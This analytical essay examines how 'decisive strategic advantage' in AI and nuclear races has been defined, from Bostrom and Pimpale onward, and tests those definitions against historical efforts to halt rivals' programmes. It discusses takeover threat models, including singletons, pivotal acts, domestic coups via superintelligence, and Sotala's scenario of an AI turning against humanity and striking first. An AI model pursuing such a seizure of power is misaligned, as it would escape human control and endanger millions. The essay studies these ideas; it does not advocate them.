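# Defining decisive strategic advantage in technology races

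## Where the idea comes from

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over rivals so large that its holder can win the contest against all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on whether a single artificial intelligence project could come to rule the world. Most of the debate since then has been about AI, and lately about the United States and China, but the idea applies to other technologies too. In the late 1940s the United States alone had atomic weapons, and people still argue over whether that amounted to a DSA.

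### Races, and why a leader might want to end one

In a technology race, two or more actors, usually states or companies, try to develop the same technology first because coming second is worth much less. Most technologies do not work this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats nuclear weapons as the model case because a country either has them or does not. The lead is how far the first actor is ahead of the second in time, capability or resources.

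Rivals can still catch up after one country wins a technology race. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. A leader that wants lasting security therefore has a reason to stop rivals from ever developing the technology.

There is also a less selfish reason. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that must decide whether to deploy a new technology before they know how to make it safe. Early deployment creates dangers for everybody, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. In their model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If that is right, a leader who keeps such a laggard behind also keeps the technology out of hasty use. (It does nothing about the leader's own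 haste.)

### From the intelligence explosion to the singleton

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that makes people think AI could produce such a lead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later built on this passage. In it, humanity as a whole falls behind, rather than one competitor in a race, and Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

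Bostrom (2005) brings rivals into the idea in *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. All of these could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's first example is the arms race, which is costly even when no war follows.

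Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route he described was a decisive technological lead, in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), which the leader could use "to prevent other agencies from catching up". He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force, in a world where other agencies have real power, could be costly and dangerous, and that if a singleton goes bad, no neighbouring state could overtake it or take in its refugees.

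Yudkowsky reached a similar idea through his concern with AI safety. He had warned since 2001 that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and he coined the term "pivotal act" for one possible way to prevent it. As Govind Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a pivotal act means halting every competing and possibly unsafe AI project, without asking anyone's permission, by using an AI that reliably does what its makers intend. This appears to require less power than a singleton has, because whoever performs the act must be able to stop certain laboratories but doesn't need control over matters such as taxation.

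Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied the idea to military competition between states. He argued that a government might gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI and use the time to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind could then be many technological generations behind in weapons. This accumulated gap might let the leader safely disarm rivals that had nuclear weapons, although Shulman did not expect any one generation of technology to be decisive against the one just before it.

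### Bostrom's definition

*Superintelligence* named this idea "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). Chapter 5 defines it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable a project "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Benthall, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2017). Bostrom then asks separately whether a project with a DSA would use it to form a singleton.

Some later paraphrases merge decisive strategic advantage with the creation of a singleton. Pimpale, for example, defines it as the ability to create a singleton and use it to "dictate the future". According to Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), that phrase comes from the opening question of Bostrom's chapter, which is whether one AI project will get to dictate the future. His answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. The gap narrows when ideas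 spread easily, and a government can cancel it by seizing the winnings. Of the factors that affect the gap, speed gets most of the attention.

### Why takeoff speed matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the tasks humans do. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. The takeoff is the transition from roughly AGI to superintelligence. Pimpale calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours to weeks, and slow if it takes months to years.

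Which of these to expect depends on whether improvement gets harder over time. Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its resistance to improvement. Benthall showed that if the system adds to the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy discoveries first, growth approaches a constant rate and no intelligence explosion occurs.

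These cases have very different consequences for a follower on the same path as the leader but six months behind. If progress is linear, the gap in capability stays the same size and matters less and less as both advance. If progress is exponential, the leader stays ahead by a constant multiple that depends on the doubling time. A six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month. These figures are only illustrative because, as Benthall complains, Bostrom provides no units for measuring intelligence. But they show how a short lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability.

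Bostrom observed that in past technology projects the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasted only weeks, the first project could reach superintelligence before the second had begun its own takeoff, or while the second was still far behind. If takeoffs lasted several years, they would probably overlap, leaving several projects at roughly the same level. Pimpale expects a slower takeoff from current AI because it needs long training runs, and concludes that a DSA is less likely than it seemed when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. The book predates large language models, and some of Bostrom's contemporaries expected AI to come from explicit programming, with no lengthy training to slow down each round of improvement.

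Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected on different grounds in a dissent that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This seems a strong argument against a company taking over the world when it starts with a small share of the world's resources. It is weaker against a superpower, which starts with a large share, and Christiano himself acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

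### The nuclear obstacle

Any state that hopes to dominate the world has to deal with other states' nuclear weapons, so the debate uses terms from nuclear strategy. A first strike opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation by the state that was attacked. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), each side expects the other to have enough weapons left after any first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return, so neither has an interest in attacking.

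The United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation while it was the only country with atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, which is why Pimpale treats the early Cold War as the closest analogue to being first to superintelligence. Today's leader would face that threat, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

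### The idea in policy

For about a decade this was a topic for philosophers and online forums. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a much larger audience in 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*, which was widely read in the technology industry and government. He wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as equivalent to Bostrom's term.

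Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. But the Gulf War shows only that a technological lead can win a war against a single country that has no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner needs separate arguments about submarines, drones and missile defence to extend the analogy to a nuclear power.

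He also said the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it had underwritten the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the wider outlook the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise all opponents easily. A winning state could then perform Yudkowsky's pivotal act by using threats or military action to stop every other AI programme.

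A current and more guarded example is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The company, a leading AI developer, urges the United States to tighten export controls on advanced chips and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It believes these steps could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most advanced AI, and that such a lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous. Yet Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" and dislikes the word "race", which it thinks wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

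### What "world domination" leaves open

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic describe leads of similar length over the same rival. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead in superintelligence could bring complete dominance, while Anthropic expects the contest to continue. This may be because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. But even if they agreed on every forecast, they could not use Bostrom's definition to decide whether the lead was a DSA, because it does not specify what a dominated world looks like.

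The same problem arises with historical cases, where most of the facts are known. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader proposed the American atomic monopoly as an example of a DSA, arguing that the United States could have ruled the world by dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more on the way. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing and much of its army in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace found the scenario plausible for the country as a whole, but not for any small group inside it. Someone else doubted that the United States could have kept control. The disagreement is partly about bombers and air defences, and partly about whether domination means winning the war or controlling the world afterwards, and who must have that control.

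These questions arise as soon as an analyst judges a particular case. The owner of a weapon that could disarm every other army might still be unable to govern anyone. An economy could outproduce the rest of the world combined, but it is unclear what share of output, if any, would count as dominating the world. A treaty might stop all but one group of countries from building advanced AI while leaving every government to run its own affairs.

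Attempts to sharpen the wording have helped only a little. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) proposes what he calls a more specific definition, which is having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. This is stricter, but nobody can list all possible moves, least of all those that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

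The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions what a DSA would look like, whether cyberattacks would be enough to gain one, and whether an actor could gain one by persuasion alone. Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition "fairly broad" and proposes the narrower question of whether an actor could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continued developing.

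## A definition that can be tested, clause by clause

Pimpale wrote his working definition to judge specific pathways to a DSA, such as drone swarms or cyberweapons. An actor has a DSA if it has "the unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop every other actor from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing its own development. An analyst can at least begin to apply this definition by studying laboratories and factories, instead of having to judge who rules the world.

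### What the words require

"Unilateral" means that the actor doesn't need anyone else's consent or help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that Taiwan is central to AI chip production. If the United States can cut off a rival's chip supply only while Taiwanese manufacturers cooperate, it does not have this ability on its own, though a coalition that included Taiwan might.

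"Ability" concerns what would happen if the actor tried, so an actor can have a DSA and never use it. Pimpale doesn't specify how likely success must be, but when he discusses why an actor might strike early, he imagines one that could dominate the world "with near-certainty". A standard close to that seems right, because a failed attempt against a nuclear power could destroy the attacker. It would be hard to verify, partly because a new weapon may not work properly outside the laboratory, which Pimpale lists among the criticisms of the concept.

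The clause about political will departs most from Bostrom, who treated having a DSA and choosing to use it as separate matters. Pimpale thinks that a pathway its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as a DSA. People can dispute this view, but it means that the same weapon may amount to a DSA for one government and not for another. "Plausible" sets a fairly low standard, since the analyst only has to believe that the government might act.

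"Stronger technology" implies that technology can be ranked on a single scale, but real rivals lead in some fields and trail in others. If a lead in any field counts, a country with the world's best vaccines would prevent anyone else from having a DSA. If only the overall level counts, a rival that is behind overall could still build the one weapon that matters. Bostrom's 2005 essay on singletons has a more sensible rule, in which the leader stops others from catching up "especially in technological areas essential for its security".

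The last clause requires the leader to continue its own development. A government would fail this test if it shut down every foreign laboratory by starting a war that also wrecked its own chip plants. It would also fail if it signed a universal moratorium that stopped everyone's research, including its own.

### From stopping rivals to dominating them

Pimpale argues that the ability to stop other people's research counts as decisive even in a slow takeoff, in which no project gets a sudden, enormous lead. An actor that could permanently stop its rivals' attacks and their technological development, while it kept developing, would, he writes, "eventually come to dominate the world". If the rival's level stays fixed and the leader's keeps rising, the ratio between them grows without limit.

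The argument also assumes that a large enough technological lead turns into control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that this happens automatically, because a state that builds artificial general intelligence would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. Mateusz, writing about the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of the United States, which was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but, in his judgement, did not get the government it wanted in any of them. He also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have violently turned away every attempt at contact.

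These cases count against the step from halting to dominating, because they show that a huge gap can last for decades without giving the stronger side control. They are consistent with the working definition, since the United States could surely have stopped the Taliban from developing technology stronger than its own. Pimpale could fairly reply that nobody tried very hard on North Sentinel, where, as Mateusz concedes, industrial countries have little to gain, and that "eventually" allows for a much larger gap than any of these.

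A rival with a weapon that is already good enough is a more serious problem. Suppose it has a few dozen nuclear missiles that the leader can neither find nor shoot down. Stopping the rival's research would not remove the missiles or prevent it from building more, since it can expand production without new technology. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but is still unwilling to risk losing a major city in one. This kind of deterrent depends on the absolute amount of damage the rival can do, so it makes no difference whether the leader is five or fifty times as advanced until the leader's technology can neutralize the missiles.

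Pimpale's argument avoids the problem by assuming that the leader can stop attacks as well as research. The missiles then no longer matter and the conclusion is much more plausible, but it rests mostly on that assumption. The working definition leaves the assumption out and covers only the development of stronger technology, so an actor could meet it while a rival's missiles remained as dangerous as ever. Pimpale restores the condition later in the same article, saying that a DSA must defeat some part of mutually assured destruction because a rival could otherwise deter its use. It would be safer to include this condition in the definition.

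The leader could wait for the missiles to become obsolete, but nothing guarantees that they will. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable shield.

### Complete and relative halts

In Pimpale's argument, rivals' technological development stops, but his definition allows them to keep developing as long as they don't produce anything stronger than the leader has. We can call these two thresholds "complete halt" and "relative halt".

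Let T_L(t) be the leader's level of technology at time t, and T_R(t) the level of a rival R. The leader imposes the halt at time 0.

- Complete halt: T_R(t) ≤ T_R(0) for every rival R and all t > 0.
- Relative halt: T_R(t) < T_L(t) for every rival R and all t > 0.

In both cases T_L(t) must also keep rising. A leader that is ahead at time 0 and imposes a complete halt also achieves a relative halt. The reverse is not true, because rivals can advance a long way while staying behind.

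Since the definition is about an ability, the inequality has to hold whatever the rivals try. A country that happens to be ahead and stays ahead satisfies T_R(t) < T_L(t) every year without having stopped anybody, but this is only a lead. For a DSA, the leader must be able to keep the rival below it even if the rival triples its research budget or steals the leader's designs.

For example, a leader might start at 100 on an index of technology and its only rival at 80. The leader's technology improves by 30% a year, and the leader can hold the rival's improvement to 10% a year, whatever the rival does.

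| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's level as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 371 | 129 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 207 | 6.6 |

The leader achieves a relative halt throughout, and its margin grows every year. It never achieves a complete halt, since the rival is about 2.6 times as advanced after ten years as it was at the start.

Now suppose that a secure deterrent, one that would survive any attack by the leader, requires a level of 160. The rival reaches that level after a little over seven years. The leader is then at about 674, more than four times the rival's level, but the rival can threaten unacceptable damage if the leader tries to enforce the limit on the rival's research. The leader has lost its advantage, even though the inequality still holds at that point.

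The figure of 160 might rise, because the rival needs a better deterrent to get past the leader's sensors and defences as they improve. If it rises by 5% a year, the rival takes about 15 years to reach it. If it rises by 10% a year or more, the rival never does. The outcome therefore depends on how the rival's deterrent fares against the leader's countermeasures, and a general index of technology may be a poor measure of that.

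A complete halt would keep the rival at 80, well short of a deterrent. But it would come too late against a rival already above the required level at time 0, as Russia and China arguably are now.

A relative halt has a different weakness, because a leader at 101 satisfies it against a rival at 100. Takahashi's argument suggests that such a small lead gives very little advantage. An agent that wants to dominate others must predict what they will do, and the computing power needed for many prediction problems grows very quickly with their size. He concludes that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic benefits. For example, if looking one more step ahead doubles the work, ten times the computing power adds only about three more steps. Takahashi thinks reliable superiority requires an overwhelming advantage, though he allows that a lucky temporary lead could become permanent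 if its holder used it before the others caught up.

One way to repair the definition is to keep the relative halt and add a ceiling. Let D(t) be the level at which a rival could resist enforcement. The leader must then hold every rival below both T_L(t) and D(t). Rivals could still improve their medicine, their consumer goods and most of their industry, which a complete halt would forbid for no strategic gain. The halt would be decisive because no rival could ever reach the level needed to break out of it. However, D(t) is much harder to estimate than the ranking of two countries' AI models.

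### Who counts as another actor

"All other actors", read literally, includes a country's allies, its companies and the factions within its own government.

This clause is hard to apply to allies when it is combined with the one about political will. The United States might be willing to destroy a Chinese data centre that was about to overtake its own. It could presumably destroy a British one too, but it is hard to imagine a president giving the order. If a DSA requires the will to stop everyone, the United States could lack one just because it would not attack Britain, which is absurd. An analyst could count close allies as part of the actor, in which case the advantage belongs to the alliance and lasts as long as the alliance does. It may be better to require only the will to stop those who would use stronger technology against the leader.

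Rivals can also combine. A leader able to stop any one of four countries may be unable to stop all four at once, especially if they pool their chips and researchers. Katzke and Futerman therefore hold that a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could beat all plausible coalitions of militaries and other AI systems. The working definition should probably also be read as covering what other actors could do together.

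The hardest actor for a company to stop is usually its own government. Pimpale mentions an AI laboratory with a secret drone swarm, which is valuable only while the state doesn't know about it. A government can stop companies on its own territory much more easily, because it can regulate them or seize their data centres. The same AI system might therefore give a DSA to a state but not to the company that built it.

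It also matters who inside a state would hold the advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage at home, and would make a successful coup far more likely. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. Amadori and colleagues likewise think it unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable. "The United States has a DSA" may therefore mean that a few dozen Americans have one, over their fellow citizens as well as over China. The word "unilateral" is useful because it directs attention to the smallest group that could act without anyone else's agreement.

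### When a treaty gives its leaders the advantage

Pimpale says that an actor can gain a DSA without a war. His example is a treaty-based "CERN for AI", a joint project modeled on the European physics laboratory, with strong punishments for countries that defect. He thinks it would give a DSA to the collective leadership of the countries running it. This is odd because the term suggests conquest, but here it applies to something that many people propose in order to avoid a dangerous race.

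It looks less odd next to Bostrom's singleton, which can be a democratic republic. A singleton "need not be monolithic", and it might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while a great variety of independent agents pursued their own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly list a CERN for AI as a variant of what they call the monopoly strategy, together with proposals for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They compare the CERN for AI to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Under either a CERN for AI or a Manhattan Project, one project goes ahead and the rest of the world stops, but the two differ greatly in who takes part and who makes the decisions.

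Whether a particular treaty meets the working definition depends mostly on enforcement. If countries comply only because they want to, the leaders have a promise but no ability to stop anybody. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break such promises unless there is a threat of force. A useful test is whether the remaining members could stop a large member that withdrew and restarted its own programme. If they could, they have a DSA. They may have had one before they signed, in which case the treaty has only made it easier and more respectable to use. But a treaty can also create the ability, for example if the members moved all their advanced chips to a joint site, because a country that walked out would then have to start again with almost nothing.

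The leadership must also be able to act as a unit. If each leading country has a veto, the group can punish outsiders but not one of its own leaders, so it has a DSA over some actors but not all. If every country belongs to the project, the condition is trivially met for outside states because there are none. The test is then whether the project could stop a member that broke away, and any company or group working in secret.

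A moratorium gives nobody a DSA under this definition, however strict the enforcement, because nobody continues development. Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement of this type, in which states verify that none of them is pursuing superintelligence. Such an agreement may differ less from a CERN for AI than it seems to, because an inspectorate that kept a small research programme to learn what to look for could itself gain the advantage the treaty was meant to prevent.

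### How other definitions compare

Katzke and Futerman define a decisive military advantage as an advantage over states without superintelligence that is large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. If deterrence still works once the superintelligence exists, they say, there was no decisive advantage. Unlike the working definition, their definition directly addresses a rival whose existing missiles are good enough to deter an attack, but it leaves out rivals' research.

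In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader first gains the power to defeat any opponent with little loss, and can then use that power to shut down other AI programmes. For Pimpale, the advantage consists of stopping other programmes, and domination comes later. A leader that could stop its rivals' laboratories only by fighting a terrible war would therefore not have the advantage described in the doctrine, but it might still meet Pimpale's definition if its government was plausibly willing to fight that war.

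Hendrycks and colleagues separate two levels of advantage that a "superweapon" might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue adversaries and project power widely, but nuclear deterrence survives. A "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy. They class a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's entire infrastructure, but not its nuclear forces, as subnuclear. Whether that weapon gives a decisive advantage under the working definition depends on whether the victim would use nuclear weapons to protect its laboratories, so applying the definition requires a judgement about the victim's leaders as well as the weapon. Mateusz also allows for advantages that are not decisive. The United States might become strong enough to win a war against China and its partners, but with sizeable losses, or it might get a much better bargaining position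 and still have to compromise.

Sotala (2018) proposes a lower threshold in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He argued that an AI that turned against humanity would not necessarily wait until it could take over the world. If it feared a competitor and expected its chances to get worse, it might act first, even with a slim chance of success. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Sotala therefore defined a "major strategic advantage" as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths.

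A major strategic advantage is weaker than world domination, but it neither implies nor requires the advantage in the working definition, because an actor can have the power to destroy without the power to halt rivals' research, or the reverse. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without any superhuman intelligence, yet the people who control these arsenals cannot stop one another's research. Conversely, a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips might stop every rival's AI programme without being able to kill anyone with AI.

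In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) says a decisive economic advantage (DEA) exists when feedback in the economy makes an early lead reinforce itself, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. Sytsma describes it as a capacity for dominance, distinct from the political intent to use it. A shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, presents a DEA as the economic analogue of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which it describes as capabilities so far ahead that the holder can prevent others from catching up, a relative halt. A DEA involves no act of halting, because the follower remains free to try to catch up but still falls further behind.

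| Source and term | Threshold | Scope | Duration | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale: DSA (working definition) | Can stop others developing stronger technology while continuing its own | All other actors | Not stated; permanent in the supporting argument | Part of the definition |
| Bostrom: DSA | Can achieve complete world domination | The world | Not stated | Separate question |
| Takahashi: DSA | Effective countermeasures against all possible moves | All opponents | Not stated; the result is hard to overturn | None |
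| *The Manhattan Trap*: decisive military advantage | Undermines nuclear retaliation | States without superintelligence, and their plausible coalitions | Not stated | None |
| Amadori and colleagues: DSA in the dominance doctrine | Can neutralise adversaries quickly and cheaply | The rest of the world | Lasting, once the leader uses it | Use is a separate step |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: strategic monopoly | Overturns the nuclear balance and gives complete control | Rival states | Not fixed; possibly indefinite | None |
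| Sotala: major strategic advantage | Can cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths | Human society | One catastrophe is enough | Separate question |
| Sytsma: DEA | Follower cannot restore competitive balance | A follower country or bloc | "Relevant strategic timescales" | Explicitly excluded |

Most of these definitions are vague about duration, which matters a good deal for Pimpale's. A leader that could stop all rivals for six months and then had to let them resume would satisfy his wording during those months, although few people would call the advantage decisive. Requiring a permanent halt would be too strict, since nobody could ever confirm one. A halt that lasts until the leader has the means to impose the next one seems about right. If a year of unopposed progress gives the leader better surveillance and weapons that let it stop its rivals for another three years, a fairly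 short initial halt could be enough.

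## What it takes to stop a rival's technological progress

A government that wants to impose a complete or relative halt has to take away something the rival's engineers need and keep it away for as long as the halt must last. Engineers need equipment, materials, facilities, skilled people, knowledge and money. A determined rival can eventually replace nearly all of these, but replacement can take anywhere from months to decades.

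### What a halt must act on

Equipment is an attractive target when only a few firms make it. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States could keep those machines out of China by persuading one government. A rival can respond by smuggling, using machines in other countries, building its own, or stockpiling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

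A state can try to corner the supply of a material its rival needs. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint agency to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it lacked good ore. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

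A state can bomb or sabotage a rival's facilities, but the rival usually rebuilds them in places that are harder to find or hit. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, describes the Allied campaign against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Allied planes dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943 but set production back by only a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water and equipment to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

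States have also hired away, captured, threatened and killed scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have targeted nuclear scientists, across nine national programmes. A country with good universities can train replacements, but this takes years, and some skills come only from experience. After Israel killed leading Iranian scientists, David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said that although bombing can't destroy knowledge, know-how "certainly can be destroyed".

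Written knowledge is the hardest of the six to deny. Governments can classify it, but they cannot take it back once a rival has it. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Money is somewhat easier to restrict, through sanctions, but a government can always divert it from other spending. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 while the UN tightened sanctions.

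### Delay and halt

Most of these measures only delay the rival, and sometimes they fail to do even that because the rival responds by trying harder. Suppose the rival has W years of work left at its present level of effort. An attack destroys L years' worth of work, and the rival responds by multiplying its effective effort by k. It then finishes in (W + L)/k years instead of W, so the attack delays it only if L/W is greater than k − 1. If ten years of work remain and the attack destroys three, a 30% increase in effort cancels the delay. If the rival doubles its effort, it finishes in six and a half years, three and a half years earlier than it would have without the attack.

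A state can turn a series of delays into a halt by striking again each time before the rival recovers. But it must detect every attempt to rebuild and be willing to strike each time.

Four measures help in comparing actual attempts:

- how many actors the attempt covers
- how completely it stops them
- how long the stop lasts
- how much it costs the halting side's own progress

The working definition includes requirements for all four, so an attempt that does well on only one or two does not meet it.

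### Occupation, treaty and embargo

The most thorough halt on record followed Germany's surrender in May 1945. The Allies held the territory, so they could act on all six inputs at once. They dismantled factories and laboratories, and in April 1946 they banned military research and applied work in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion. The United States took in about 1,600 German specialists over the following years, and the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946. Both countries used these specialists in their missile programmes, so imposing the halt helped their own progress, although they also had to pay for an occupation.

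Allied control loosened over time and ended in 1955, when West Germany regained most of its sovereignty. As part of that settlement, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and it has kept the promise. But this halt covered only one country, which had already lost a world war, so it is poor evidence of what a leader could do to an undefeated rival.

Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all uranium mines and all plants able to make bomb material in every country. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had both the bombs and the knowledge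 of how to make them. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and continued its own bomb project without pause.

The United States and its allies then tried an embargo, which did not need Soviet consent. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 and dissolved it in 1994. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or, from the early 1950s, to China. The embargo lasted longer than any other attempt discussed here. The members' own research went on as before, although their companies lost sales.

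The Western embargo on technology exports to the Soviet Union, coordinated through CoCom, was far from complete. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union fell a long way behind in computing and from the late 1960s largely copied IBM's designs. The embargo probably contributed to this, but so did central planning, and nobody has a good way to separate the two. Under the embargo, the Soviet Union still tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, launched the first satellite in 1957 and built an arsenal as large as America's. Even if the West did achieve a relative halt in computing, this did not keep the Soviet Union below the level needed to deter an attack.

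### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israel lost very little in the raid, and for years people cited it as proof that a single strike could stop a nuclear programme.

Using new Iraqi sources, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". It also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. In her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain the know-how it would need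 if it later acquired one better suited to making plutonium.

According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats his figures. Such round numbers are probably rough, and much of the money was wasted, but k would still have been well above 1.

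Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor shows that destroying the most visible facility can leave a rival with a larger programme that outsiders know less about. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped bombing during the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States didn't know where they were or that they existed. Iraq would not necessarily have been further from a bomb if Israel had left the reactor alone, since Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway, and France refused to give Iraq any more nuclear help after the raid.

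### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It cost the attackers little and started no war. But Iran replaced the destroyed machines and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013.

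An agreement reached in 2015 did more to slow Iran's nuclear program. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium stock, along with close inspection. American officials estimated that this raised the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The limits held until after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

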